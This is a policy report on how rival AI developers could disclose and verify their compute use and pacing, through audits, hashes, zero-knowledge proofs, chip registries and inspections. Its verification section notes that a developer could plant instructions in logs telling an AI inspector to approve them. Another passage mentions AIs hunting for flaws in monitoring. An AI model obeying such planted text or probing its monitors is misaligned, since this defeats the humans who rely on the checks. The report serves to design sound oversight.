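The US federal government has so far left oversight mostly to the companies. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it calls for:

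1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The reports go to each company's own board, so a company could comply fully without its competitors or the government learning anything about its pace.

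California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk can bring fines of up to $1 million per violation.

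The summaries of internal use cover models that rivals can't observe. But they concern risk, not pace, and California exempts them from its public records law. The threshold is also a problem because, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to collecting the figures that mutual disclosure would need. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also report serious incidents and, on request, provide technical documentation that includes training compute and time. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine companies that don't comply.

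Several rivals must therefore report the same kinds of facts to the same office, in some cases before a model is finished. The Commission can publish a list of the models it considers systemic risks, but it has to protect trade secrets, so it can't pass one company's training details to another. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market and largely exempts research before that point, so a developer that kept its best model internal could argue that it didn't have to report anything to the Commission.

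A government would be a stronger recipient than METR if the law let it demand all the relevant figures and tell every participant whether the others were within an agreed limit. The participants would still have to trust the government. American companies might accept a federal agency's word about one another, but a Chinese developer would have much less reason to.

### Publishing the evidence

Publishing the figures removes the need to trust an intermediary's judgment, which matters most when experts disagree about how to make that judgment. Ajeya Cotra thinks they still disagree about how to judge the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could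 verify. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

Her argument applies well to METR's November report, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. It applies less to simple figures, such as the number of chips running on a given day. Two competent auditors with the same logs should get nearly the same count, so a rival could reasonably accept their word. Participants in a pacing agreement would therefore have to publish less if it relied more on simple counts.

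Published figures, though, are also available to companies and governments that have promised nothing in return. A developer that publishes its compute allocation can no longer offer it in exchange for a rival's.

### From one-way access to an exchange

Very little of this disclosure is mutual. METR reports on Anthropic, four assessors report on parts of OpenAI's safety work, and every developer that complies with the White House accord reports to its own board. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information, but not about their pace of development.

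Reporting to a shared third party would be the simplest way to make disclosure mutual. Five developers would need ten two-way arrangements if they dealt directly with one another, but only five if they all reported to one evaluator. The evaluator could also apply the same definitions to every company, which matters when companies measure capability and compute differently.

It would also hold five companies' secrets and be an obvious target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

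METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could ask them the same question about the same period, such as what share of their compute went to capabilities research in a given month, and release neither answer until it had verified both. It can't currently make that comparison because it has permission to study only how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how well OpenAI's models behave.

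## Proving a figure without revealing how the model was made

If METR asked both companies what share of their compute went to capabilities research, each would have to back up its answer by opening its job logs, which also record how it builds its models. A developer might therefore accept a limit on its research but refuse to prove that it was complying. Methods for making the proof less revealing range from rounding a number to using cryptography that can take a thousand times as long as the work it checks.

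### What each figure gives away

Competitors could copy a developer's training methods, or bring forward a launch to beat one they saw coming. Thieves and spies could use a list of data centres and their security arrangements. Job logs can also contain customers' conversations. This table ranks the figures from least to most revealing:

| Figure | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer is within an agreed limit | Little beyond the answer |
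| Total compute | Little that outsiders don't already estimate, unless a breakdown by site shows where the chips are |
| Share of compute by use | The company's priorities, and possibly a coming launch if the shares change suddenly |
| Score or loss of an unreleased model | How good the next product will be |
| Size and dates of training runs | When the next product will arrive and, alongside its score, how efficient the company's methods are |
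| Data, settings and code of a run | The methods themselves |
| Complete job logs | All of the above, and customers' data |

The order of the table is a matter of judgment. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. This argument is convincing for total compute but much less so for the lower half of the table.

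The evidence for a figure usually reveals more than the figure itself. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per token for each parameter, or weight, that the model uses, so a run with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. The total alone doesn't reveal the number of parameters or tokens, but an auditor needs both to confirm it from the records. How to balance the two is one of the main decisions in designing a model. METR had the same difficulty at Anthropic, where some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

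### Rounding, waiting and answering yes or no

The simplest protection is to round the figure or report a band, such as "below 20%". The band has to be narrower than the slowdown it is meant to reveal. On a capability index that rises by 16.6 points a year, a ten-point band could hide seven months of progress.

A developer can also publish late, since a training secret loses value as rivals catch up. But the delay gives a cheater more time before anyone responds. In the earlier repeated game with d = 0.7, the agreement survived a lag of three months but not four. An auditor could see the figures immediately and report any cheating, while everyone else waited for publication.

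A third party could add up all the participants' figures and publish only the total. If there are only two developers, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's, but with five, four would have to pool their figures to expose the fifth. Because the total doesn't show which developer broke the agreement, it is better for tracking the industry than for enforcing a limit.

To check one company, an auditor could read its logs in a closed room on a computer with no network connection, and take out only a statement in an agreed form. But the auditor would remember the logs and might later work for a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that AI systems could do this work and output only a non-sensitive result. It estimated that this was one to four years away and would require models that are harder to trick. Otherwise, a developer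 could plant text in its logs instructing the AI inspector to approve them.

An audit reveals least when it gives only a yes or no to an agreed question. An auditor who can keep asking can still work out the figure, since seven well-chosen questions are enough to find a percentage to the nearest point. The participants should therefore fix in advance the questions and how often anyone may ask them.

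### Sealing a log today and opening part of it later

A developer could still rewrite its log before the auditor arrived. A hash commitment prevents this without revealing the log. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Here is how a developer could seal eight weeks of a training log:

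1. It attaches a long, secret random number to each weekly entry and hashes the two together, which gives eight fingerprints.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, and then one.
3. It publishes the last fingerprint today.
4. Three months later, an auditor asks for week 5. The developer hands over that entry, its random number and three fingerprints: one for week 6, one for weeks 7 and 8 together, and one for weeks 1 to 4.
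5. The auditor hashes the entry, combines it with the three fingerprints in turn and compares the result with the published one. If they match, the entry hasn't changed since the developer sealed it. The other seven weeks stay secret.

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, a rival could compute the fingerprint of "the run started on 1 March", do the same for every other date of the year, and see which fingerprint matched.

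A commitment can't show that the log was true when the developer sealed it. It helps if the auditor chooses which week to check only after the log is sealed, because the developer can't know which entry it will have to defend. *OVIG* (2026) applies this to training. The company running the job commits to a series of checkpoints (saved states of the model) and only then learns which intervals the auditors will examine. Hashing so much data in sequence would slow training considerably, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) splits it into chunks that the AI chips hash in parallel.

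Some commitments also let a developer prove a total without revealing the figures behind it. In a standard scheme, the seal for a number x is g^x · h^r, where g and h are public, r is a secret random number, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Multiplying the seals for jobs of 40, 25 and 35 chip-hours gives a valid seal for 100, so the developer can open the total and keep the three jobs sealed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using such commitments to reveal coarse counts of training data without revealing individual records. They would work equally well for a report on compute allocation, but someone would still have to check that the company had put each job in the right category.

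### Secure hardware

Developers could instead agree on a program that reads the logs and outputs only the totals, and run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine whose contents even the owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the program, or fingerprint, and signs a certificate containing it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how anyone can compare that fingerprint with that of the published source code. OpenAI said in November that it was testing such hardware to answer customers' prompts privately.

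This method is fast, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the way it built the protection. The developer under inspection also owns the machine and can physically attack it for as long as it likes. The certificate shows only which program ran, so a false log would still produce a false total with a valid certificate.

### Shavit's plan to check training runs

Much of the current work develops a plan by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted governments to be able to confirm that a company's large training runs followed agreed rules, without seeing its data or models. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) The plan has four main steps:

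1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of them. The developer can't swap in false weights because it doesn't know when the next copy is due.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. It gives inspectors only the hashes.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and collect the recorded hashes.
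4. The developer loads the real transcript onto a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats short segments of the training to see whether each leads to the next checkpoint, checks the run against the rules, and reports whether it passed.

If a fraction q of the developer's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, the number of chips that inspectors must sample to have a probability p of finding at least one is

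n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Suppose the developer has 1.74 million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in H100-equivalents, and the rules forbid runs above 10^26 operations. At full speed, about 3,170 H100s, or 0.18% of the stock, could do 10^26 operations in a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have taken one in the past month, so q is 0.0017. Inspectors then need to inspect about 1,300 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run, though Shavit's method guarantees this only for runs that reach twice the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, they would need to inspect ten times as many chips.

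The inspections look affordable, but step 4 is an unsolved problem. Repeating a training run gives slightly different results because of hardware noise, so the cluster can only check for an approximate match, and researchers have forged transcripts that passed earlier tests of this kind. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their training data before a run begins, but he saw no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of the data during training. This limitation matters more now that so much progress comes from reinforcement learning.

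### What researchers have built since

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to a practical version of the replay. Its software records every update of the weights in a signed chain of hashes and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. If a developer falsified 300 updates, the check would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. In a test on a two-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

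The system was designed for academic research, where the usual worry is that someone trained on the test questions. The model ran on two chips, while a frontier run uses many thousands. The record also depends on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which the trainer must not be able to forge. A frontier developer would have far more resources to attack it than most academics.

Other teams collect the evidence outside the chip, so they don't have to wait for new chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on the network cables record what the machines send each other. The operator commits to these records, and isolated machines later recompute a random sample. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.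 The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures too.

An even less intrusive sensor measures only electricity. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours and fitted a model to the current during permitted work (answering queries or sitting idle). The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need a second check. And if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

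### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is red. The man puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

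To prove a step of training, a developer commits to the model and its data and rewrites the calculation as a vast set of equations. The checker then issues random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Checking takes seconds at most, but producing the proof is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these results, each from a single GPU:

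| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| A model's performance on 512 tokens that an auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Text as the model writes it, in a system from the vendor Attestable | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens |

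The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the method adjusts only a small add-on to the model. At that ratio, proving every step of a 25-day training run would occupy the same chips for 68 years. Proving one step in 10,000 would add only about 10% to the work. That would mean 100 proofs in a run of a million steps. If the developer had falsified 5% of the steps, the chance of checking at least one false one would be over 99%.

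In 2023 Shavit dismissed cryptographic proofs as far too inefficient for large training runs. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue the opposite in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They point out that laws based on training compute currently depend on developers' own reports.

Checking a limit on pretraining loss would require much less than a proof of the whole training run. The 131-second proof shows how well a sealed model does on the auditor's text, and the work needed to produce it doesn't depend on how long training took. A developer could use such a proof to confirm its loss without handing over the model. But it could also seal a weaker model and leave its best one out of the test, so the auditor would still have to establish which models exist.

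### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Arms-control scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but the measurements that would show this also reveal its design. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. Both sides then have to trust the instrument. The owner fears that it stores the measurements, and the inspector fears that a hidden switch can turn the light green.

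*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to check a warhead without ever recording the secret. The two sides begin with a reference warhead that both accept as real. Suppose a beam of neutrons would add 1,200 counts to a detector behind one part of it and 3,000 to a detector behind another. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with 3,800 and 2,000 counts, so both finish at about 5,000. The inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons through at the first point, that detector finishes at about 5,300, which is unlikely to be chance because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 150.

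The owner could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A set made for the fake has an even chance of being used on the real warhead and exposing the fraud, so repeating the test soon makes it very unlikely that cheating will go undetected. Princeton researchers demonstrated the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

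The method confirms that two objects are the same, but pacing rarely requires that comparison. Developers have no agreed reference training run, and each new run is meant to differ from the last. The closest parallel is an inspector checking whether the model that staff are using is the one that passed its safety tests, which is among the claims Amodo hopes to make checkable.

A warhead inspector also examines an object the owner has brought out, while a slowdown requires evidence that something is absent. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* addresses part of this problem with a method meant to show that a data centre is doing no frontier training without revealing its other work. The method can't cover undeclared data centres. Finally, an inspector learns little about how to build a warhead from a green light, but proof that a rival's loss has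 fallen below 0.70 shows every other developer that the goal is within reach.

### What developers could use now

With the equipment they already have, developers could round their figures, delay releasing them, admit an auditor to a closed room and publish hashes. Replaying randomly chosen training updates works on small models, but nobody has yet tried it on thousands of chips or on reinforcement learning. Network taps and current sensors need no new chips either, but they are still in pilots and laboratory tests. Shavit's on-chip records need the chipmakers' help, and many older chips lack the necessary security features. Cryptographic proof of an entire frontier training run is probably the furthest off.

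*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, judged that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026) observes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that, for now, a treaty to pause training would probably mean switching data centres off. Better tools would let them run again for permitted work. American companies that partly trust one another could start with much less verification.

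Hashing is worth starting before any agreement exists, because nobody can backdate a published hash. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts. If Anthropic had published a hash of its training schedule last summer, it could now reveal one entry and show whether its next model had been due to start pretraining in November. A developer could cheat by hashing several schedules and revealing the most flattering one, so each participant would have to file the hash of only one schedule in an agreed place.

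## Checking that the figures are true and complete

A published hash can't show that a training schedule was accurate when the company filed it, or that it listed every run. Similarly, a company reporting its compute may have used the declared compute for something other than what it reported, or may have left some compute out. Lifland treats checking for these as separate jobs for the auditor, because a company can cheat in either way.

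Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide each problem again, which gives four ways to break a rule on compute:

- misdescribe a declared job
- declare a forbidden job accurately and hope nobody notices
- run undeclared jobs on declared chips
- use chips that nobody has declared

A cheater will choose whichever carries the least risk of discovery, so an arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check.

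### Testing the log with a random sample

A frontier developer's log would have too many entries to read, so the auditor samples them at random, weighted by compute. In effect, the auditor numbers every chip-hour in the log, picks numbers at random, and finds the job that each chosen chip-hour belongs to. The auditor then reads the job's code, asks the engineers what the job was for, and decides whether the company put it in the right category.

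Suppose the company has misclassified entries that make up 2% of the logged compute. Each draw has a 98% chance of missing them, so the chance that 150 draws include at least one is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. This depends on weighting the draws by compute. If the whole 2% were in one job out of 10,000, an auditor who picked 150 jobs without regard to size would include it only 1.5% of the time.

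An error of 2% is worth catching because, by Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's stock at the end of 2025, it amounts to about 24,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in two months. Smaller errors take more samples to find. If the company has misclassified only 0.2%, one sample of 150 has a 26% chance of including an example, but sampling 150 from each of six fortnightly reports raises the chance to 83%.

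These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every misclassified job in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%, and restoring it takes about 300 entries. A sample is also better for detecting errors than for estimating their extent. An auditor who finds three bad entries in 150 would estimate an error of 2%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. Narrowing that range to about one percentage point either side of the estimate would take about 750 entries.

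### Compute that never enters the log

An auditor who samples entries from a company's log can't detect computing that was never logged. Suppose a company declares a million H100-equivalents, and its log accurately shows that it uses 200,000 of them for capabilities research. It also rents 150,000 elsewhere for the same research and doesn't log them. The company reports a capabilities share of 20% when the true share is about 30%, and the auditor could read every entry in the log without finding a mistake.

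To find missing entries, the auditor needs an independent total to compare them with. For known chips, the auditor can calculate that total. A million chips supply 336 million chip-hours in two weeks, and the entries, including idle time, should add up to that. If they add up to 320 million, the company has left 16 million chip-hours unaccounted for, which is about what 48,000 chips supply in two weeks. But this comparison can't reveal undeclared chips, because they are absent from both totals.

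### Following the chips

Chip sales are the obvious source of another total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, draw on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This rough figure, which has no stated margin of error, serves as an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

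Outside estimates of a single company's computing power are so imprecise that they can reveal only a very large lie. Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic at the end of 2025 includes both 900,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the company could have declared either figure without contradicting the estimate.

Manufacturers' records would be much more exact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends following chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so counting new ones is fairly easy. The millions already in use are harder to count because no central body kept track of them.

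A registry of owners would also make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such a run is less efficient than one in a single cluster, so it needs more chips, and more of them would be in the registry. The registry is less useful if the cheater can combine new chips with older, unregistered ones.

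Several leading developers rent much of their compute, so an auditor has to compare the declaration with cloud companies' contracts and bills. Cloud companies may also notice odd patterns of use. Seferis and Fist concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up or altered their jobs to avoid a rule. Bills won't reveal compute that someone else rents on the developer's behalf. They are also little help with a company such as Google, which owns its chips and would be supplying both sets of records.

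### Looking for the buildings

Undeclared chips still need power and cooling. How visible they are depends on how many there are in one place, as these figures from Koopmanschap and Barten show:

| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
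| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on that single analysis for their estimate that satellites can detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

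Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most businesses, but so does a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store. A site drawing 0.1 MW is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The search also depends on the power companies' cooperation.

### Inside a known data centre

Inspectors can visit a declared site, check that a random sample of the listed chips is there, and install cameras to make sure none leave. They can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes challenge inspections, which a party to an agreement could demand at a particular suspected site. Evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the others in the same operation.

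Network monitoring covers the jobs that a data centre runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which the operator must show that its declared jobs account for all the data entering or leaving a data centre. This could expose an undeclared job on a known cluster, but not undeclared clusters elsewhere.

Power sensors such as Kimpson's have the same limitation. Even on known chips, it is still an open question how tightly they could limit hidden work by an operator determined to deceive them (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026).

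A cruder approach is to make the chips bad at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A developer could then keep serving customers without inspectors having to read its code.

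Even perfect monitoring of known chips would not prevent a developer from using a small secret data centre to work on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes this, but argues that monitoring is valuable because it would stop a cheater from using those algorithms on the largest clusters.

### Asking the people who work there

Some staff would know about undeclared chips, because someone has to install them, pay for them and run jobs on them. Staff can also say whether the log describes a project accurately, since an engineer knows whether a "safety" project is really meant to improve the next model.

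The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about hidden compute. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 95% with 150 people but only 33% with 20. In practice the chance with 20 would probably be lower still, because a company would choose them for their loyalty.

Interviews, unlike whistleblowing, don't depend on anyone volunteering. An auditor can question several people separately and look for inconsistencies, but will learn nothing from staff who don't know about the hidden work or who lie well. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both methods unclear for these reasons, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes both as likely to work. Neither needs new technology, so a designer can put both in place quickly. To keep trade secrets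 from leaking, Baker and colleagues would have whistleblowers report privately and only on narrowly defined subjects.

Such a programme also needs someone who can act on a report. An evaluator bound by Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI could do little with a single whistleblower's account, because those terms restrict publishing an employee's unconfirmed remarks.

### How much error would remain

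Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method for verified compute allocation disclosure could verify a real slowdown. A company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat, and the method's logging, sorting and outside review aren't robust enough to withstand attempts to do so. They worry most about a company using compute outside the company or passing off capabilities research as something else. They also mention conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about.

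They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. This estimate depends on the company accepting the stricter audit. It must also depend on auditors finding almost all the outside compute, because hidden chips and mislabelled jobs both count towards the error. The estimate is a judgement about a system that nobody has yet tested against a real cap.

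If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities research could really be using 26%. That wouldn't hide the fall from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's example, but it could hide the difference between a 20% cap and the 15% cap they use to estimate a year's delay.

For Anthropic at the end of 2025, 6% would have been about 71,000 H100-equivalents. A single hidden site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range would exceed that. The estimate is therefore more believable for a company whose suppliers let others inspect their records than for one whose government helps it hide chips.

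### Six layers, and how long they take to build

Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, propose using several kinds of evidence at once, in six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer would address all four ways of cheating.

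Combining layers helps a great deal if each one covers everything. Three independent layers that each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation have a 94% chance together. But if only one of them can detect hidden data centres, a cheater who builds one has a 60% chance of being caught. A cheater could also combine a small violation on known chips with a small one on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues would guard against this with a margin, for instance by setting the limit for each at half the amount that matters.

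Their plan covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would not cover a small experiment that produced an important new method. They judge that the three layers involving people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical layers can probably be circumvented until much more research has been done.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives lead times for establishing where chips are:

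| Method | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | None, if governments grant access |
| A registry of chip owners and locations | Less than a year |
| A secure device attached to existing chips | One to two years to develop, and another to manufacture and install |
| Secure location reporting built into new chips | At least two years, and more than another year for the new chips to make up most of the stock |

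The last two methods would measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could have a different machine reply from the declared address.

Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report assumed strong political support for the work. Two years later, David (in Somerville) still judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends public research programmes and building a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show how the parts work together.

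### Whether verification is feasible soon

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods are enough, because an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to conceal from inspectors who worked inside laboratories and data centres, questioned staff and examined the machines. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology.

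Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is much more skeptical. If AI were improving itself rapidly, an inspection system that took several days to notice cheating might be too slow. The cheater might also have millions of AIs, each as capable as a human expert, looking for flaws in the monitoring. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between these two. It describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

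The two sides disagree mainly about how much hidden compute a cheater needs, and for how long, to gain a dangerous lead. Inspections, suppliers' records and whistleblowers offer a good chance of detecting 100,000 chips used for several months, but probably not a few thousand chips, or chips used for only a few days.

Hiding a large training run will probably get easier, though nobody knows how quickly. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need nearly five months for a run of 10^26 operations at 40% of the chips' rated speed. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after about 15 months 1,000 chips could get the same result in the same time, in a building with only as much cooling equipment as a supermarket. A real slowdown in research would extend those 15 months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*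 estimates that governments might need about a year to put its technical restrictions in place, and that finding ways around them would take at least another year unless AI was doing the research very quickly.

American companies could begin with existing methods. A company hiding 50,000 chips would have to conceal them from its suppliers, its lenders and many of its own staff, and an auditor could question any of them. But a government willing to help hide the chips could silence most of these people.

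## Setting limits, reading the reports and responding to a breach

Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer used 40% of its compute for capabilities research in March. To judge that figure, its rivals need to know how much the developer used before and what limit it had promised to keep to. They also need to have agreed how they will respond if it exceeded that limit.

### The baseline date

A developer that knows the baseline date in advance can make its later cuts look larger. It could start training runs early, or generate data early for future models, so that capabilities research takes an unusually large share of its compute around that date. Choosing a past date avoids this if the records are reliable, and averaging over a quarter is safer than using a single week.

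The participants also have to decide whether each developer's limit depends on its own baseline. If everyone must cut by half, a company that has already slowed gets a lower limit than one that hasn't, which discourages companies from slowing first. Limiting every company to the same percentage of its compute avoids this penalty, but the allowance then grows as the company adds chips. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests limiting spending on compute for AI research to zero, or to 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026. The 10% allowance would stay fixed as the company grew, so if total compute spending quadrupled in a year, the allowance would be only 2.5% of the new total.

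### The limit

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes three kinds of limit. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits cap the rate of progress. He thinks sustainable pacing needs all three, in sequence.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much delay some limits would bring. His figures appear here with Dean and Larsen's estimate for a compute cap:

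| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
| A 60–90 day wait before a new model works on its successors | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| One six-week delay to pretraining while research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

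The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them to every small improvement in their models. All these numbers are very uncertain, but a pretraining delay plausibly does the least, since research continues. Amodei recommended the 60–90 day wait, but Anthropic adopted the 14-day one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this gap to the pressure to keep up with competitors.

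AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only perhaps nine months after it finished training. This rule has the most effect when models are improving quickly, because nine-month-old models are then much worse than new ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as a wait or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait slows it more in the long run.

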